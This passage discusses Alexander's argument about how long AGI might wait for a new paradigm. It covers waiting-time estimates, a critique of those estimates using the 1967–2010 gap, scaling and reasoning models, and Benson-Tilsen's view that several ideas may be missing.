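In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, also from May 2026, Alexander applies the same rule to the claim that AGI is far away because it needs a new paradigm. The rule gives a median wait of nine years for an advance as important as the transformer and sixteen for one as important as deep learning, with a 25% chance of much shorter waits. He thinks the actual waits will be shorter than these estimates, because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously and AI systems are starting to help them.

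The rule can be tested on his own list of past advances, which has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network design, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 2009, the rule would have given a 1 in 43 chance of another advance within a year. So the rule can make an advance look furthest away just before it happens, which is a problem for anyone who uses it to argue for a long wait.

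Alexander also expects a new paradigm to take effect faster than the transformer did. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time building up to large models, and they now have the data centres. Companies have little reason to try risky alternatives while scaling still works. If scaling stopped working, he thinks there would be a few months of confusion while companies tried ideas they already had, and then progress would resume where it had left off.

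The events of 2024 fit this account well. OpenAI's gains from pretraining slowed, and within months reasoning models became the main source of progress. But reasoning was easy to add because developers could train it into their existing base models. A system like the one LeCun wants, which learns by predicting abstract descriptions of video, would probably need new data and a new round of large training runs.

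Alexander's estimates also assume that only one advance is missing. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI lacks many of the ideas evolution found, and if developers have to find several of them one after another, the total wait will be longer. Nobody has a good way to count the missing ideas, so Alexander's estimates show that a needed paradigm could arrive within a few years, but not how likely that is.
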